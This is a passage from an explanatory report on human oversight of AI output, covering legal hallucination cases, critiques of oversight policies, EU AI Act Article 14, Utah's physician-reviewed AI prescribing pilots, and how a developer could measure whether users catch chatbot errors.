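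Specialised tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research showing hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. A lawyer who trusts such a tool because it was built for the profession may check its answers less carefully than an ordinary chatbot's.

Sometimes an invented source gets past more than one professional. Charlotin lists a May 2026 case involving both a prosecutor and a judge, in which Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. In another, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In both cases a higher court could still correct the mistake. Litigants also have opponents who want to find their errors, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have neither safeguard.

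### Rules that require human oversight

Governments have relied on human checkers too. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because someone is supposedly watching. When something goes wrong, the overseer may then take the blame instead of the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

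Automation bias can persist even after people are explicitly told to verify the output. Green therefore wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their reasons to public review. The same rule for chatbots would require the developer to show that users catch errors, instead of holding users responsible for every error they miss.

Chatbot users often bear the consequences of their decisions themselves and can take their time looking things up. They might therefore check more carefully than a government official who has a long queue of cases and is often deciding for somebody else. But the lawyers and self-represented litigants also had a personal interest in being right, and it did not protect all of them.

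Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output, which the Act calls automation bias. Companies and public bodies that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

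The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and grading students. Asking a chatbot for homework help normally falls outside it, so these rules don't require anyone to train the pupil or confirm the answer. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, even for trained overseers. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's mistakes became more aware of them but didn't get better at spotting them.

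### Physicians as the checkers in Utah

Utah has allowed several companies to test AI systems that prescribe medicines, with physicians checking their work. One of them, Nolla Health, announced on 5 October 2026 that the state had authorised its pilot (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). Its system assesses acne and can prescribe only a few low-risk topical treatments. It must either block patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected, or refer them to a physician.

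Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of review:

| Stage | What physicians check | What the company must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | – |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions every week, after the system has issued them | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
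| 3 | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% | Continued good results |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the system from prescribing. After a critical failure or severe adverse event at any stage, physicians resume full review.

In the first stage, the rules require physicians to check every prescription, and a patient cannot act on one they have rejected. The design therefore fixes c and a at or near 100%, and the main unknown is how well physicians recognise a bad prescription. ChatGPT's terms leave the user to decide whether to check an answer, to recognise errors and to act on what they find.

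Utah also treats liability differently. Its 2026 agreement with Nolla (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*) bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. The company therefore has a financial reason to make the checks work.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot that lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The board objected that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who renew medicines without a proper assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

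The state has since tightened the conditions for moving Doctronic to lighter review. The company originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This prevents good results on a common, simple medicine from hiding a lack of evidence on a rarer one. Similarly, for chatbots, a high detection rate on easy questions is weak evidence of the rate on hard ones.

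A third company, Legion Health, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, though. The physicians see the system's recommendation before they approve it, so automation bias could make them agree too readily. A high score would then partly reflect careless review. The state could test this by planting a few errors. Rare failures may also not show up in a small sample. If a system handled 300 cases that called for a hard stop and missed none, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

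Physicians could not review every answer a general chatbot gives, and most answers don't need their review. For everyday chatbots, the useful part of the Utah model is that the company has to produce evidence before the state relaxes its checks.

### What a developer would need to show

A developer that wants to count users as a safeguard would first need to know how users respond to the chatbot's real mistakes. It could recruit people who agree to share their conversations and browsing, have experts find the wrong answers, and then check whether the users noticed the errors, looked up those answers and acted on them. Participants should not know that the study is about errors until it ends.

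Such a study would have to be large. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, it would need up to about 385 wrong answers to estimate the share of errors that users stop. If 5% of answers are wrong, experts would have to check around 7,700 answers to find that many, and more if several came from the same person. Adolescents and people new to a subject would each need their own sample, because a good average could hide a group that catches almost no errors.

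Researchers would also need separate figures for serious errors. If one error in 20 could do serious harm, finding 385 serious errors would mean checking about 154,000 ordinary answers. Planting errors is more practical, as long as participants also see right answers and the researchers correct every false one before anyone can act on it. Researchers should also report how many right answers participants rejected.

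The developer would also have to repeat the measurements after a major update, because the remaining errors and users' habits may have changed. The old figures could overstate how much protection users now provide.

Finally, the developer would need to commit in advance to a minimum result and to what it will do if users fall short. For example, it could have the model abstain more often on medical questions or keep a feature away from under-18s. Outside auditors should verify the figures, as they do in Utah, because the developer has an interest in a favourable result. To be cautious, the developer should credit users only with the low end of the estimate, which would be about 13% if they stopped 17% of the errors in a sample of 385. It should give them no credit for any group or subject without measurements.
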